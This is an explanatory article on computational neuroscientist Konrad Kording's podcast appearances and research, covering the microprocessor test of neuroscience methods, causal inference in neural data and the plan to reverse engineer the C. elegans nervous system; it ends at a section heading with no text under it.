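# Konrad Kording's interviews and talks on brains, AI and understanding

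## Who Konrad Kording is, where he has spoken, and the microprocessor test

Konrad Kording (also spelled Körding; born in Darmstadt in 1973) is a computational neuroscientist who uses mathematics and data analysis to study how brains work. He is a professor of neuroscience and bioengineering at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-founder of Neuromatch, which runs online schools and conferences in his field. He also co-directs Learning in Machines & Brains, a research program of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Since 2018 he has argued in podcasts, panels and lectures that neuroscience rarely shows what causes what in a brain. More recently he has argued for simulating whole nervous systems from their measured parts instead. In some of the same conversations he compares AI with human intelligence and says how worried he is about AI.

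Kording trained as a physicist. The University of Pennsylvania's *Konrad Kording* page lists a diploma (1997) and a doctorate (2001) from the Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, then fellowships in Zurich, in London and at MIT. He became a professor at Northwestern University and the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago, and moved to Penn in 2017. In Numenta's *Interview with a Neuroscientist*, a two-part podcast from 2019, he introduced himself as "a failed experimentalist". His doctoral recordings from the visual cortex of cats had not gone well, so he turned to math and computation. For years he studied movement and worked as a Bayesian, treating the brain as a system that weighs evidence by its reliability. By 2019 he thought he might be "a little more connectionist than Bayesian", closer to the view that intelligence comes from learning in large networks of simple units.

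Neuromatch began in 2020, when the pandemic closed the field's summer schools. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Konrad P Kording, PhD* page, he has trained over 10,000 students in more than 100 countries through it. An interviewer for Good Science Project's *Konrad Körding* (2022) asked him to explain his research in lay terms. He said he tries to understand how the brain works and how intelligence works, in brains and in machines, and that he believes the two questions are linked.

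### Where he has spoken

Kording has appeared most often on *Brain Inspired*, Paul Middlebrooks's podcast on neuroscience and AI. Middlebrooks interviews researchers at length, does not aim at a general audience, and reached his 250th episode in November 2026. Kording first appeared in *BI 014 Konrad Kording* (2018). Four months later he returned with his wife, the economist Ioana Marinescu, for *BI 027 Ioana Marinescu & Konrad Kording* (2019), on quasi-experiments, which are situations where chance or a rule assigns a treatment almost as a randomized trial would. For his hundredth episode, Middlebrooks asked many former guests the same few questions, and Kording answered at least two of them, in *What Ideas Are Holding Us Back?* (2021) and *Do We Have the Right Vocabulary and Concepts?* (2021). A later episode featured a live panel, and Winamp's podcast directory lists him as one of its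 six members.

The 2019 interview with Matt Taylor, community manager at the brain-theory company Numenta, is especially useful because it has a full transcript. The longest listed conversation, at about two and a half hours, is on the Juan Benet Podcast. Its show notes are undated, but the episode was online by July 2026.

| Date | Appearance | Format |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2018 | Brain Inspired 14 | Interview, 41 minutes |
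| January 24 and February 22, 2019 | Numenta On Intelligence 8 and 9 | Interview in two parts |
| February 11, 2019 | Brain Inspired 27 | Interview with Ioana Marinescu, 80 minutes |
| March 21 and 28, 2021 | Brain Inspired specials 100.4 and 100.6 | Short answers among many guests |
| 2021 | SuperDataScience 469 | Interview |
| 2023 | The Rhys Show | Interview |
| 2023 | Learning Bayesian Statistics 84 | Interview |
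| December 11, 2023 | Brain Inspired 180 | Panel, 89 minutes |
| 2024 | Theoretical Neuroscience 8 | Interview with Gaute Einevoll |
| June 2025 | Kempner Institute symposium, Harvard | Symposium |
| By July 2026 | Juan Benet Podcast | Interview, about two and a half hours |

### Some terms

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. It passes signals on at synapses, the junctions between neurons, whose strength can change with experience. An artificial neural network is loosely based on this. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. NeuroAI is research that uses AI to study brains, or knowledge of brains to build AI.

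A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a system, such as stimulating one neuron, to see what happens. Much of neuroscience doesn't use perturbations. Researchers show an animal something, or let it move, and record its neural activity. If a neuron spikes more for some stimuli or movements than for others, they say it is tuned to them.

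### A chip in place of an animal

In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected advances in molecular biology to move the bottleneck of brain research from getting data to interpreting them. It is hard to test methods of interpretation on a brain, because nobody has the right answer to check the results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore ran their field's standard methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

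Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502 as their model organism. It was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. The Visual6502 team had already dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. This gave Jonas and Kording a connectome of 3,510 transistors, tiny electrical switches, and a simulation good enough to run commercial games. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviors. The simulator was far too slow for anyone to play them, and each run covered the first ten seconds after the machine started up.

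Any electrical engineering student can give the correct explanation of such a chip, which is hierarchical. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on modules such as the registers, which hold one byte each, and the arithmetic logic unit, which can add two of those bytes. This unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how far each method led toward this explanation.

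They began the experiments proper with lesions. In an animal, an experimenter destroys some tissue and sees which abilities are lost. Here they forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) The usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly label some of those 186 Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors. They belong to general-purpose components such as adders, and Jonas and Kording thought the pattern unlikely to hold for other games. A lesion is a perturbation, so its causal effect is real, but it reveals very little about what the part does.

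To measure tuning, they treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted a transistor's recent spike count against the brightness of the last pixel the console had drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. Yet none of the five whose curves they published directly affects the pixel's brightness. They guess that the tuning appeared because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

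The correlation analysis used 64 transistors over the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, which would suggest that the transistors act independently. To test that, Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to destroy any coordination, and the numbers of transistors firing together were then quite different from those in the real data. Neural recordings also show weak correlations in pairs and strong ones in groups, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. The chip's statistics look much the same, even though its transistors interact in very simple ways.

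Other methods came closer to explaining the processor but did not succeed. Granger causality counts one signal as influencing another if its past helps to predict the other's future. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals, some of which followed the chip's clock and one of which followed the switch between reading memory and writing to it. These findings are true, but someone who knew only them would still not know what an instruction or an adder is.

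Jonas and Kording already had all the data there was, so collecting more could not have helped. They blamed the approach, and suggested using tasks that isolate a single computation, theories to guide what researchers look for (anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one), and methods for finding hierarchy.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that a designed chip is a poor stand-in for an evolved brain. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Neurons are analog and noisy, have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and can take over the work of damaged neighbors. Jonas and Kording accept that this calls for caution, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyze, so a method that fails on it is hard to trust on a brain. The chip is deterministic, has one type of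 transistor where the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and is fully accessible to the experimenter. They compare its scale to that of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, rather than that of a mouse.

This reply is good but incomplete, because a system can be smaller and still be the wrong kind of system. Every program on a processor reuses the same few parts, which is why the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor is absurd. Large brains specialize far more, as the authors say, and to that extent a lesion or a tuning curve should reveal more in a brain than in a chip. They answer that the specialization is only rough, and that even in the primary visual cortex neighboring cells behave very differently. They also concede that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating one operation instead of starting up a whole game. The study shows that results that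 look just like published brain results can come from a system where the usual interpretation is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever offers that interpretation. It does not show that these methods fail on brains. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same kind of check to artificial networks, which, unlike a chip, get their structure by learning.

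Kording made the point about tuning again in both parts of Numenta's *Interview with a Neuroscientist*. In the first, he said that tuning from a single experiment "means almost nothing" until someone tries the resulting theory on a very different experiment. As an example, he cited a finding that signals related to an animal's own movement turn up all over the visual cortex. In the second, he described a task in which you press with your right finger whenever you see a face. The muscle's activity will correlate strongly with faces, but he said it would be "perfectly pointless" to conclude that the muscle processes faces.

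### What would count as understanding

We know what it means to understand the 6502 because a textbook explains how it works. Trained neural networks have no such textbook. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already pointed out that researchers can know a network's every connection, the activity of every unit, its learning rule and its whole training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

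Timothy Lillicrap and Kording proposed an answer in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Less than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Such code fixes an architecture (which units feed which), an objective (the error to reduce) and a learning rule. The commonest rule takes one line:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the error and η is a small step size, so every weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After training, the network has millions of weights that contain information about many types of object, and these are much harder to understand than the code. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far simpler than the tuning and connections that result. If so, neuroscience would do well to study the rules.

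Kording had made the argument to Numenta's listeners five months before the paper, using dinosaurs as his example. He knows things about dinosaurs, he said, so a satisfactory model of him must contain that knowledge, along with everything else he has learned from the world. Such a model cannot be compact, and he doubts that people can understand a model that isn't. Taylor objected that one can separate what a brain has learned from the substrate that did the learning. Kording agreed and said that perhaps the right things to ask about are the substrate, the learning algorithm and the quantities that the brain optimizes. He then applied the point to Numenta's own theory, which relies on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. He suggested that we might learn more from their tuning about the environments in which laboratory rodents grow up than about brains.

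A game for the 6502 chip is stored in memory, outside the processor, so the textbook can explain the processor without mentioning Donkey Kong. In a neural network, the same weights hold the knowledge and do the computing, so the two can't be separated as cleanly. But the dinosaur argument only rules out models that are both complete and short. A partial account, such as one of how Kording reaches for a cup, could leave out what he knows about dinosaurs.

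A short recipe doesn't guarantee much understanding either. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a brief reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) set a different standard, by which you understand neural networks if, when told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, you can reply that it has 101. The example is half a joke, but a person can know every line of the code and have no idea what changing one of them will do. In December 2021, Kording moderated a Neuromatch panel on whether to study how the brain computes or how it learns. World Wide (2021), a seminar archive, lists Surya Ganguli, Matteo Carandini, Anna Schapiro and Blake Richards as the panelists.

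Later work on AI provides evidence for and against the claim. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorize its training examples abruptly starts to generalize, and typically becomes simpler inside. Trained weights can thus become more compact, though presumably only when the task has a compact solution, and facts about dinosaurs do not. On the other side, researchers can measure, copy and alter everything inside a language model, which no one can do with a brain, yet as of July 2025 they had many intriguing findings and little consensus on a framework for them.

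## 2018 to 2023: why correlation in brain data does not show cause

At the end of their second Numenta interview, Matt Taylor invited Kording to speak on a topic of his choice, and Kording chose causality. Neuroscientists want to know how neurons and brain areas make things happen, he said, but most of their findings are correlations. For example, they show someone a face and see what the brain does. In his view, much of the field has come to treat correlation and causation as equivalent because "it's just so easy to measure correlations." He advised Numenta to read the literature with this in mind, because any model of the brain has to specify what one neuron does to another.

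Some ordinary experiments do show a cause. In *#84 Causality in Neuroscience & Psychology, with Konrad Kording* (2023), an episode of the podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics, Kording granted that an experimenter who shows randomly chosen pictures can conclude that the pictures change a neuron's activity. But the brain computes by having neurons make other neurons fire, and random pictures don't reveal whether one neuron makes another fire. He said he would need to "reach in and tap" the first neuron to find that out.

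### A hidden neuron

The causal effect of neuron A on neuron B is how much B changes when something outside changes A and nothing else. A confounder is a hidden common cause, which makes A and B vary together though neither affects the other. Suppose a third neuron, Z, drives both:

A = Z + noise in A

B = Z + noise in B

Z and the two noises are independent, and each has a variance of 1. A and B then each have a variance of 2. All they share is Z, so their covariance is 1, which gives

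correlation of A and B = 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

slope of B on A = 1 / 2 = 0.5

A researcher who records A and B but not Z will find that B is, on average, half a unit higher for every unit by which A is higher. This slope does not measure the strength of a connection from A to B, because A does not appear in the equation for B. If the researcher drives A up with an electrode, B does not change.

Confounding can also hide a connection. If A inhibits B with a strength of −0.5, then B = −0.5A + Z + noise. The slope is now −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the two neurons look unrelated despite their strong connection.

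Neurons can predict B well without having any effect on it. In the first version of the example, A predicts 25% of the variance in B. If the researcher records a hundred neurons like A, each driven by Z with its own noise and none affecting B, together they predict 49.5%, just short of the 50% maximum that the noise in B allows.

If the researcher had also recorded Z, a regression on both A and Z would have given A its correct coefficient of zero. This is rarely possible in a brain, because a recording of several thousand neurons is large by current standards, a human brain has roughly 86 billion, and any of the unrecorded ones may be Z. In Kording Lab's *Machine learning for causality?*, an undated set of slides, Kording warns that the bias from omitted variables can be arbitrarily large relative to the signal, and that more data does not remove it. The researcher only becomes more confident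 in the wrong estimate. The slides also include simulations in which correlation follows causation well in a small network and much less well in a big one. Timing doesn't show whether A causes B either, since Z may reach A a few milliseconds before it reaches B, and A's past activity will then predict B's future activity.

Kording's earlier field, the Bayesian study of the brain, had a related problem. People locate a ball or their own hand much as Bayesian statistics prescribes, so many researchers inferred that the brain must have Bayesian machinery built in. But in the Learning Bayesian Statistics interview, Kording said that a network of about ten artificial neurons, trained only to make good estimates, behaves the same way. The behavior shows that people solve the problem well, but many mechanisms would produce it. He added that the simple theories of how neurons might carry out the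 Bayesian calculation, popular in the early 2000s, have mostly not held up.

### Stimulating at random

The most reliable remedy is to randomize, as medicine does, by tossing a coin on each trial to decide whether to stimulate A. Z has no influence on the coin, so on average Z is the same in stimulated and unstimulated trials, and any difference in B beyond chance must come from the stimulation. In the example, there will be no such difference. Randomizing matters as much as stimulating. If an experimenter stimulates whenever the animal looks alert, alertness becomes a confounder, since it may raise B by itself.

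Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures A's total effect on B, including effects that pass through other neurons. It also needs many trials. With B as noisy as it is here, 400 stimulated and 400 unstimulated trials give a difference with a standard error of 0.1. That is too imprecise to detect a weak connection, and a cortical neuron has thousands of weak inputs. These limits help explain Kording's answer when the host, Alex Andorra, asked what he would do with unlimited time and resources. He said he would use large-scale perturbations to find out how every input of every neuron influences its output.

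Researchers can seldom randomize when they study people. *Claim causality with clarity* (2023) lists ethics and cost among the reasons, and adds that an "intervention" on a human brain may be anything from mild stimulation to surgery. Its discussion draws on a 2022 review that Kording wrote with Shan Siddiqi, Josef Parvizi and Michael Fox. The review offers six criteria for judging causal claims in such cases, including whether a larger dose has a larger effect.

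### Borrowing from economics

Economists can't randomize who loses a job or drops out of school, so they have spent decades working out how to find and analyze quasi-experiments. *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research* (Marinescu, Lawlor and Kording, 2018) describes these methods and how psychologists and neuroscientists could adapt them. Kording and Marinescu discussed the subject on Brain Inspired two months later. The show notes recommend Judea Pearl's *The Book of Why*, a popular introduction to causal reasoning, and link to a post by Stefan Schubert on "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its caveats as people repeat it.

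One method uses what economists call an instrument. Kording's slides use the example of whether eating grain makes ducks lay more eggs. Healthy ducks might both eat more and lay more, so comparing big eaters with small ones proves little. An instrument is something that changes how much grain a duck eats, has no link to its health, and can affect the eggs only through the grain. A lottery for access to the feeder would work. Some ducks will ignore the grain even if they win, and others will find grain even if they lose, so only ducks whose eating depends on the lottery provide information. If six ducks in ten are like that, the effective sample is 10 × 0.6² = 3.6 ducks. Kording suggests using machine learning to predict from other data which ducks won't respond to the lottery, and leaving them out. This raises the effective sample to six, but the result then applies only to the kind of duck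 that remains.

Kording later applied regression discontinuity to neurons. His medical example of the method uses A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% and above. Comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones would not isolate the effect of treatment, because the treated patients are sicker. But a patient at 6.5 and one at 6.4 hardly differ, and a little measurement noise could have swapped their results. The analyst keeps only patients in a narrow band around the cutoff and plots a later outcome, such as the next A1C, against the first result. Separate lines fitted to the patients below and above the cutoff will generally not meet at 6.5. The gap between the lines at that point is the effect of crossing the cutoff.

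In practice some doctors treat at an A1C of 6.3 and others wait, so crossing the cutoff changes only the chance of treatment. The analyst then divides the change in later A1C at the cutoff by the change in the treatment rate. If treatment becomes 10 percentage points more common at the cutoff and later A1C drops by 0.05, treatment lowers A1C by an estimated 0.05 / 0.10, or half a point, in patients whose treatment depended on the cutoff.

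This assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly across 6.5. The assumption fails if doctors push borderline results over the cutoff for patients they are worried about, or if some other benefit, such as insurance cover for a dietitian, starts at the same number. The estimate also applies only to patients near the cutoff, and someone with an A1C of 9 may respond quite differently. Few patients are that close, and including those further away makes the two groups less alike. Suitable cutoffs are also scarce. In his slides, Kording describes quasi-experiments as "usually not possible", though he was working on a way to search medical records for every threshold that might work.

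### A neuron near its threshold

Neurons also have a cutoff, the level of input at which they spike. In *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, Lansdell and Kording (2023) propose that a neuron could use this cutoff to estimate the effect of its own spikes.

They want to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many connections should change to improve a result. Kording explained it to Andorra with an example from salsa dancing. He puts his foot in the wrong place, his wife steps on it, and something in his brain ought to change so that it doesn't happen again. But it is hard to tell which neurons were responsible, because many that were active at that moment had nothing to do with the mistake. In an artificial network, backpropagation calculates how much the error would change if one weight changed and the others did not. Kording had told Numenta that backpropagation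 is "just a causal inference algorithm". The calculation requires complete knowledge of the network, which no neuron has.

An earlier theory, which Kording cited as an account of how songbirds learn, has neurons experiment. They add or drop spikes at random and become more active in situations where extra spikes brought more reward. It works, but it needs a lot of noise in the system. Without added noise, a neuron that compares the times it spiked with the times it didn't runs into confounding, since it may have been silent because its owner was asleep. Lansdell and Kording's solution is to compare only the near misses:

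effect of a spike ≈ average reward when the input was just above threshold − average reward when it was just below

Close to the threshold, small fluctuations decide whether the neuron fires, almost like a coin toss. If outcomes are better when it fires than when it doesn't, the neuron should fire more in that situation. When the input is far below the threshold, it should not learn. Kording finds this biologically plausible because a neuron in that state has very little calcium inside it, and without calcium its synapses don't change. The abrupt jump of a spike makes the estimate of its effect possible, though engineers usually regard the jump as a nuisance because the calculus behind backpropagation needs smooth functions.

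The calcium argument shows only that neurons could learn this way, not that they do. The method also relies on the assumptions of regression discontinuity. If two neurons received the same input and had the same threshold, they would always fire together, and the estimate would credit each of them with the effect of both. Reward also depends on many other neurons, so a single neuron would need many near misses before its own contribution stood out. A direct test would hold reward fixed, vary how close the input comes to the threshold, and check whether synapses change only when it comes close.

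### Training a detector

Kording's slides also describe a way to find causes that doesn't depend on a convenient cutoff. It starts from the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general-purpose learning eventually beats the solutions people design, as it did in chess and speech recognition. Statisticians design methods of causal inference by hand, so perhaps a machine could learn a better one from examples where the causes are known.

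The examples came from the simulated microprocessor in his 2017 study, where perturbing the chip shows which transistors affect which others. Kording's group gave a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the activity of two transistors and trained it to predict whether they were connected. They used half of the data for training and the other half for testing. By his account, the transformer worked well, tolerated noise, and could be applied to other games after training on Donkey Kong alone. He also shows the approach on gene networks and simulated brain scans.

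None of these is a recording from living neurons, and he lists serious drawbacks himself. The detector is biased, people can't understand how it reaches its answers, and it needs a lot of data in which the causes are already known. Getting that data from a brain means stimulating many neurons first. A trained detector might then extend the results to neurons that nobody has stimulated, if those neurons behave like the ones in the training data.

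### Objections

Even when randomized, stimulation with an electrode or a flash of light can make cells fire in combinations that never occur in an animal's normal day. The measured effect is real, but it may not hold during normal activity, because the brain is so nonlinear that the effect of one part on another depends on what everything else is doing. Gentle stimulation of one neuron at a time stays closer to normal activity, but it produces smaller effects and requires more trials. Quasi-experiments avoid this problem by using variation that already exists, which makes them useful even where stimulation is possible.

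A second objection is that many purposes don't require knowing the causes. Kording agrees, and some of his own work depends on this. For a person who has lost an arm, an engineer wants to read from the brain where the arm should go. In the Learning Bayesian Statistics interview, Kording called the question of how the brain works "just a distraction" from that job. His group published a software package that decodes movements from neural activity with standard machine learning, and he said that many labs use it. A hidden Z does not matter here as long as it keeps driving A and B in the same way. Predictions can fail when someone intervenes, for instance with a drug or a stimulating implant, because the intervention can break the relationship they relied on.

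A listener on Numenta's forum raised a different doubt in the thread *Nervous about this next interview with Konrad Kording*. Physicists gave up following single molecules and did very well with the statistics of a whole gas, and the listener asked why neuroscientists shouldn't do the same. The listener also noted that this works because the statistics of a gas are so robust, while a brain is far more diverse. Moreover, physicists know that squeezing a gas raises its pressure because they have squeezed it. A theory about whole populations of neurons may turn out to be the right one, but it too would need an experiment in which someone changes the population and observes the effect.

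Neuroscientists also disagree about what "cause" means. *Claim causality with clarity* reports that some of them use the word for an event that produces another event, while others use it for a factor on which an event depends. Kording's usage is closer to the second, since he asks what would change if A were different. Someone who wants to know the physical process by which A acts on B could accept his whole argument and still find that a randomized experiment doesn't fully answer their question.

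Kording's wording has grown blunter over the years. On Numenta in 2019, he encouraged people to start thinking about causality. According to the abstract for his Stanford lecture of May 2023, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Causality in neuroscience* (2023), he would warn about misleading causal interpretations and discuss emerging ways to do better. In June 2025 he spoke at Harvard's symposium *Frontiers in NeuroAI* (2025) under the title "Causality: Why Most Claims to Causality are Bogus". According to the Kempner Institute, which hosted the symposium, he explained why causes are so hard to uncover in neuroscience, but also how researchers can still identify them in some situations.

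### Whether papers can be trusted

Random assignment does not help if a figure in the published paper comes from a different experiment. Kording's first Brain Inspired interview also covered software that searches the biomedical literature for reused images. Acuna, Brookes and Kording (2018) ran it on 2 million figures from 760,000 open-access articles in *Bioscience-scale automated detection of figure element reuse*. The algorithm finds matching regions even if someone has rotated, cropped or resized the image or changed its contrast. It then estimates which matches have biological content, since a repeated logo or axis label is not a sign of a problem.

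Reuse can be innocent, as when a paper compares two methods on the same image, but it is suspicious when an old picture reappears as the control for a new experiment. To judge which reuses were suspicious, a panel of three people read the captions and articles behind a set of matches. From their verdicts, Acuna and colleagues estimate that reviewers would unanimously find about 9% of the biological reuses at least suspicious. This is a share of reuses, not of papers. Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues had earlier checked 20,621 biomedical papers by eye and found image problems in about 3.8% of them.

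The problem persists, even in the kind of study that should give the strongest evidence about causes. Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* (October 2025) covered an analysis that found problematic images in more than 200 papers on preventing brain injury after a stroke. Some images appeared in several papers, supposedly showing different experimental conditions. *Misconduct Detection* (Brookes, 2025) reviews 15 years of work to detect such problems and the new tools that have made it faster.

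Kording worries about honest scientists fooling themselves as well as about fraud. He and Hao Ye have developed a free curriculum on scientific rigor, which covers confirmation bias and other common errors. In *Learning scientific rigor*, a March 2025 interview in The Transmitter, he says there is no systematic way to learn good practice, and that as a student he felt he was soaking it up from his supervisor.

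He returned to the subject on the Juan Benet Podcast, where he spent about seven minutes on AI and scientific rigor. According to Video Highlight's *The Power of a Single Neuron*, a machine-made summary of the conversation that may contain errors, he uses AI to look for logical flaws in his own work and to check whether the papers he cites support his claims. Surprisingly often they don't, even after his many years in the field. He apparently wants AI to add friction to work, whereas most people want it to make work easier, and he described an app that challenges students when their research questions are vague. One of his students is comparing the methods sections of papers with the code their authors actually ran.

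## 2023 to 2026: from recording brains to simulating them from their parts

Random stimulation shows how neurons affect one another, but in most animals nobody can stimulate more than a tiny fraction of them. By 2023 Kording was arguing that the field should start with an animal small enough to stimulate completely. Researchers usually record activity and estimate the influences behind it, but many different sets of influences would fit the same recordings. *Let us simulate a nervous system*, Kording's undated abstract for a Foresight Institute talk, calls this approach "generally ill-posed". He writes that simulating a nervous system requires a list of its neurons and a description of how each one responds to the others.

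Kording proposed reverse engineering *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. He and Einevoll discussed the idea for an hour and a half in *On reverse engineering of the roundworm C.elegans* (2024). According to the show notes on Chartable, he proposed it because he thinks large-scale recordings from mammals, combined with data analysis, will not be enough to explain how their brains work.

### The worm program

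*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023), on which Kording is last author, sets out the plan. It treats every neuron and muscle cell as a function that turns the activity of its input cells into its own activity. Researchers would measure all of these functions and combine them into one model, which would control a simulated body in a simulated environment. The model would succeed if it behaved as real worms do, even when perturbed.

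For the measurements, they suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein. Most worms would then have it in one, two or three random neurons, and a flash of light over the whole animal would stimulate only those. A device with tiny fluid channels would line up ten paralyzed worms under a microscope, which would film calcium signals, a stand-in for neural activity. An existing strain has color-coded neurons, so software could identify each neuron and researchers could pool data from thousands of worms. One setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year, and there are roughly 90,000 ways to pick one neuron to stimulate and another to watch.

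Haspel and colleagues estimate the recording time with a simple formula:

T = c² × K × Δt

Here K is the number of parameters that describe one neuron, and Δt is the time needed to estimate one parameter, about 10 seconds. The factor c accounts for inputs that vary together. If two input neurons nearly always fire at the same time, a recording shows their joint effect but not how much each contributes. Random stimulation makes them fire more independently, which keeps c at 3 or below. With K = 10,000, the total is 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours (the paper misprints this as 250 days). Recording 900 worms for 1,000 seconds each would be enough.

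The value of K, 10,000, is a guess. The paper gives a plausible range of 1,000 to 100,000, which would take 25 to 2,500 hours of recording. The guess is fairly generous for a worm neuron, which has about 30 inputs. Those inputs form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so 10,000 parameters would allow one for every input, pair and triple, with more than half left over. A human cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, which form 49,995,000 pairs. At 90 seconds each, the pairs alone would take more than 140 years of continuous recording. The paper calls the method apparently infeasible for such neurons.

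Earlier attempts to model the worm fell short. Researchers have had most of its connectome since 1986, and the OpenWorm project built a detailed simulation of its body and muscles. Haspel and colleagues praise that project and attribute its limits to missing data, since nobody had run experiments designed to measure how each neuron affects the others. Their own plan also has gaps. Individual worms differ in their wiring, and researchers disagree about how much. A neuron in a paralyzed worm may not respond as it would in a crawling one, though the team would test the model against recordings from moving animals. The plan also leaves out learning, because it takes longer than the experiments.

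### Wiring, molecules or theory

In late 2023, Kording defended studying the worm to people who preferred other approaches, on a Brain Inspired panel moderated by Paul Middlebrooks. The panel was part of a meetup of Aspirational Neuroscience, a nonprofit run by Kenneth Hayworth that offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a "nontrivial" memory from a static connectome. Hayworth's example of a trivial memory came from Anthony Zador's laboratory, which trained some mice to lick left for a high tone and others to lick left for a low one. The researchers could tell from the strength of certain synapses which rule a mouse had learned. Nobody on the panel could say exactly what makes a memory nontrivial. Kording said he can tell a swimmer from a dancer by their muscles, but that nobody would be happy to call that decoding a memory.

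Srinivas Turaga, who models the fruit fly at the Janelia Research Campus, thought his field could eventually simulate a whole fly. Kording replied that simulating a fly is much further off than simulating a worm. Models built from the fly's connectome predict some properties of neurons better than chance, he said, but a connectome shows only structure, and many of the molecules at work are unknown. In the worm, experimenters can stimulate every neuron and find out what it does, and with about 30 inputs per neuron they have a realistic chance of capturing even nonlinear effects. He did not expect anyone to manage that in the fly soon. Another panelist, who had imaged a whole fly brain, answered that flies do more interesting things than worms and that nobody will know what a connectome can predict until they try.

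Turaga agreed that details of single neurons matter, but said "my bet has been that it's the connectivity that matters more." He pointed out that in machine learning, a network's architecture counts for more than the properties of its units. Measurements of behavior and large-scale activity could supply what the wiring doesn't determine. Chemists similarly model molecules without simulating every electron.

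Kording objected that if a model has many more parameters than anyone can measure, many versions of it will fit the data equally well. He said of the connectome that "if you don't also give me the molecules, you can learn very little." He was thinking especially of ion channels, the pores through which electric charge enters and leaves a neuron. The density of these channels along a neuron's branches affects how it responds, and he believes these densities hold a significant part of what an animal has learned. He argues that neurons must have some way to determine how their synapses should change, and since a channel is "just like a synapse that's always active", they should be able to adjust their channels too.

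Hayworth challenged this from the floor. A monkey responds to a complex image within about 250 milliseconds, which leaves about ten milliseconds for each stage of processing. That is long enough for electrical signals but not for slow chemistry, and researchers already explain some responses in the visual cortex by the synapses alone. He asked which channels vary in ways that nobody can predict. Kording did not name any. He answered that researchers traditionally couldn't see how channels are distributed over a cell, so modelers assumed a constant density within each cell type, which the data never properly supported. This is a good reason to measure channels, but it doesn't show that they store memories.

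Kording and Turaga agreed on what would settle their dispute. Turaga's approach should work if neurons in a network stabilize one another, because small errors in modeling each neuron will then fade, but the details are indispensable if errors accumulate as signals go around the network. Kording said nobody knows where real brains lie between these extremes, and Turaga agreed.

Tomás Ryan, who studies memory at Trinity College Dublin, thought both of them were starting in the wrong place. He recalled Noam Chomsky's remark that filming all the traffic in Manhattan would be a poor way to derive Newton's laws. Biologists worked out the genetic code decades before they could sequence whole genomes, and Ryan argued that neuroscience likewise needs a testable theory of how brains store information before more maps will help. A panelist objected that all cells read RNA in the same way, while every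 neuron reads its inputs differently. Ryan's argument is strong against the hope of reading a memory off a map but weaker against simulation, because a simulated worm could behave correctly even if nobody knew how it stored information. Kording had said at the start that he would count a simulation as decoding.

### How much one neuron can compute

Turaga's bet is more likely to succeed if neurons are simple. In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (2020), Jones and Kording tested how much a single complicated neuron could do. Unlike a unit in an artificial network, a real neuron receives its inputs on branching fibers called dendrites, which can combine signals nonlinearly before they reach the cell body. Jones and Kording modeled the dendrites as a tree in which signals merge two at a time, with a nonlinear step at each junction, and let the same input arrive on several branches. They trained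 the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

The show notes of the Juan Benet Podcast summarize the result as a model of one neuron that "can solve MNIST" and computes more like a three-layer network. *Backpropagation Neural Tree* (2022) points out that the model only had to choose between two classes, which is easier than choosing among ten digits. The researchers also trained it the way engineers train artificial networks. The result shows what dendrites make possible, but no one has shown a living neuron reading digits. Still, if real dendrites do anything similar, two neurons with identical connections could compute quite different things.

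### What wiring has predicted so far

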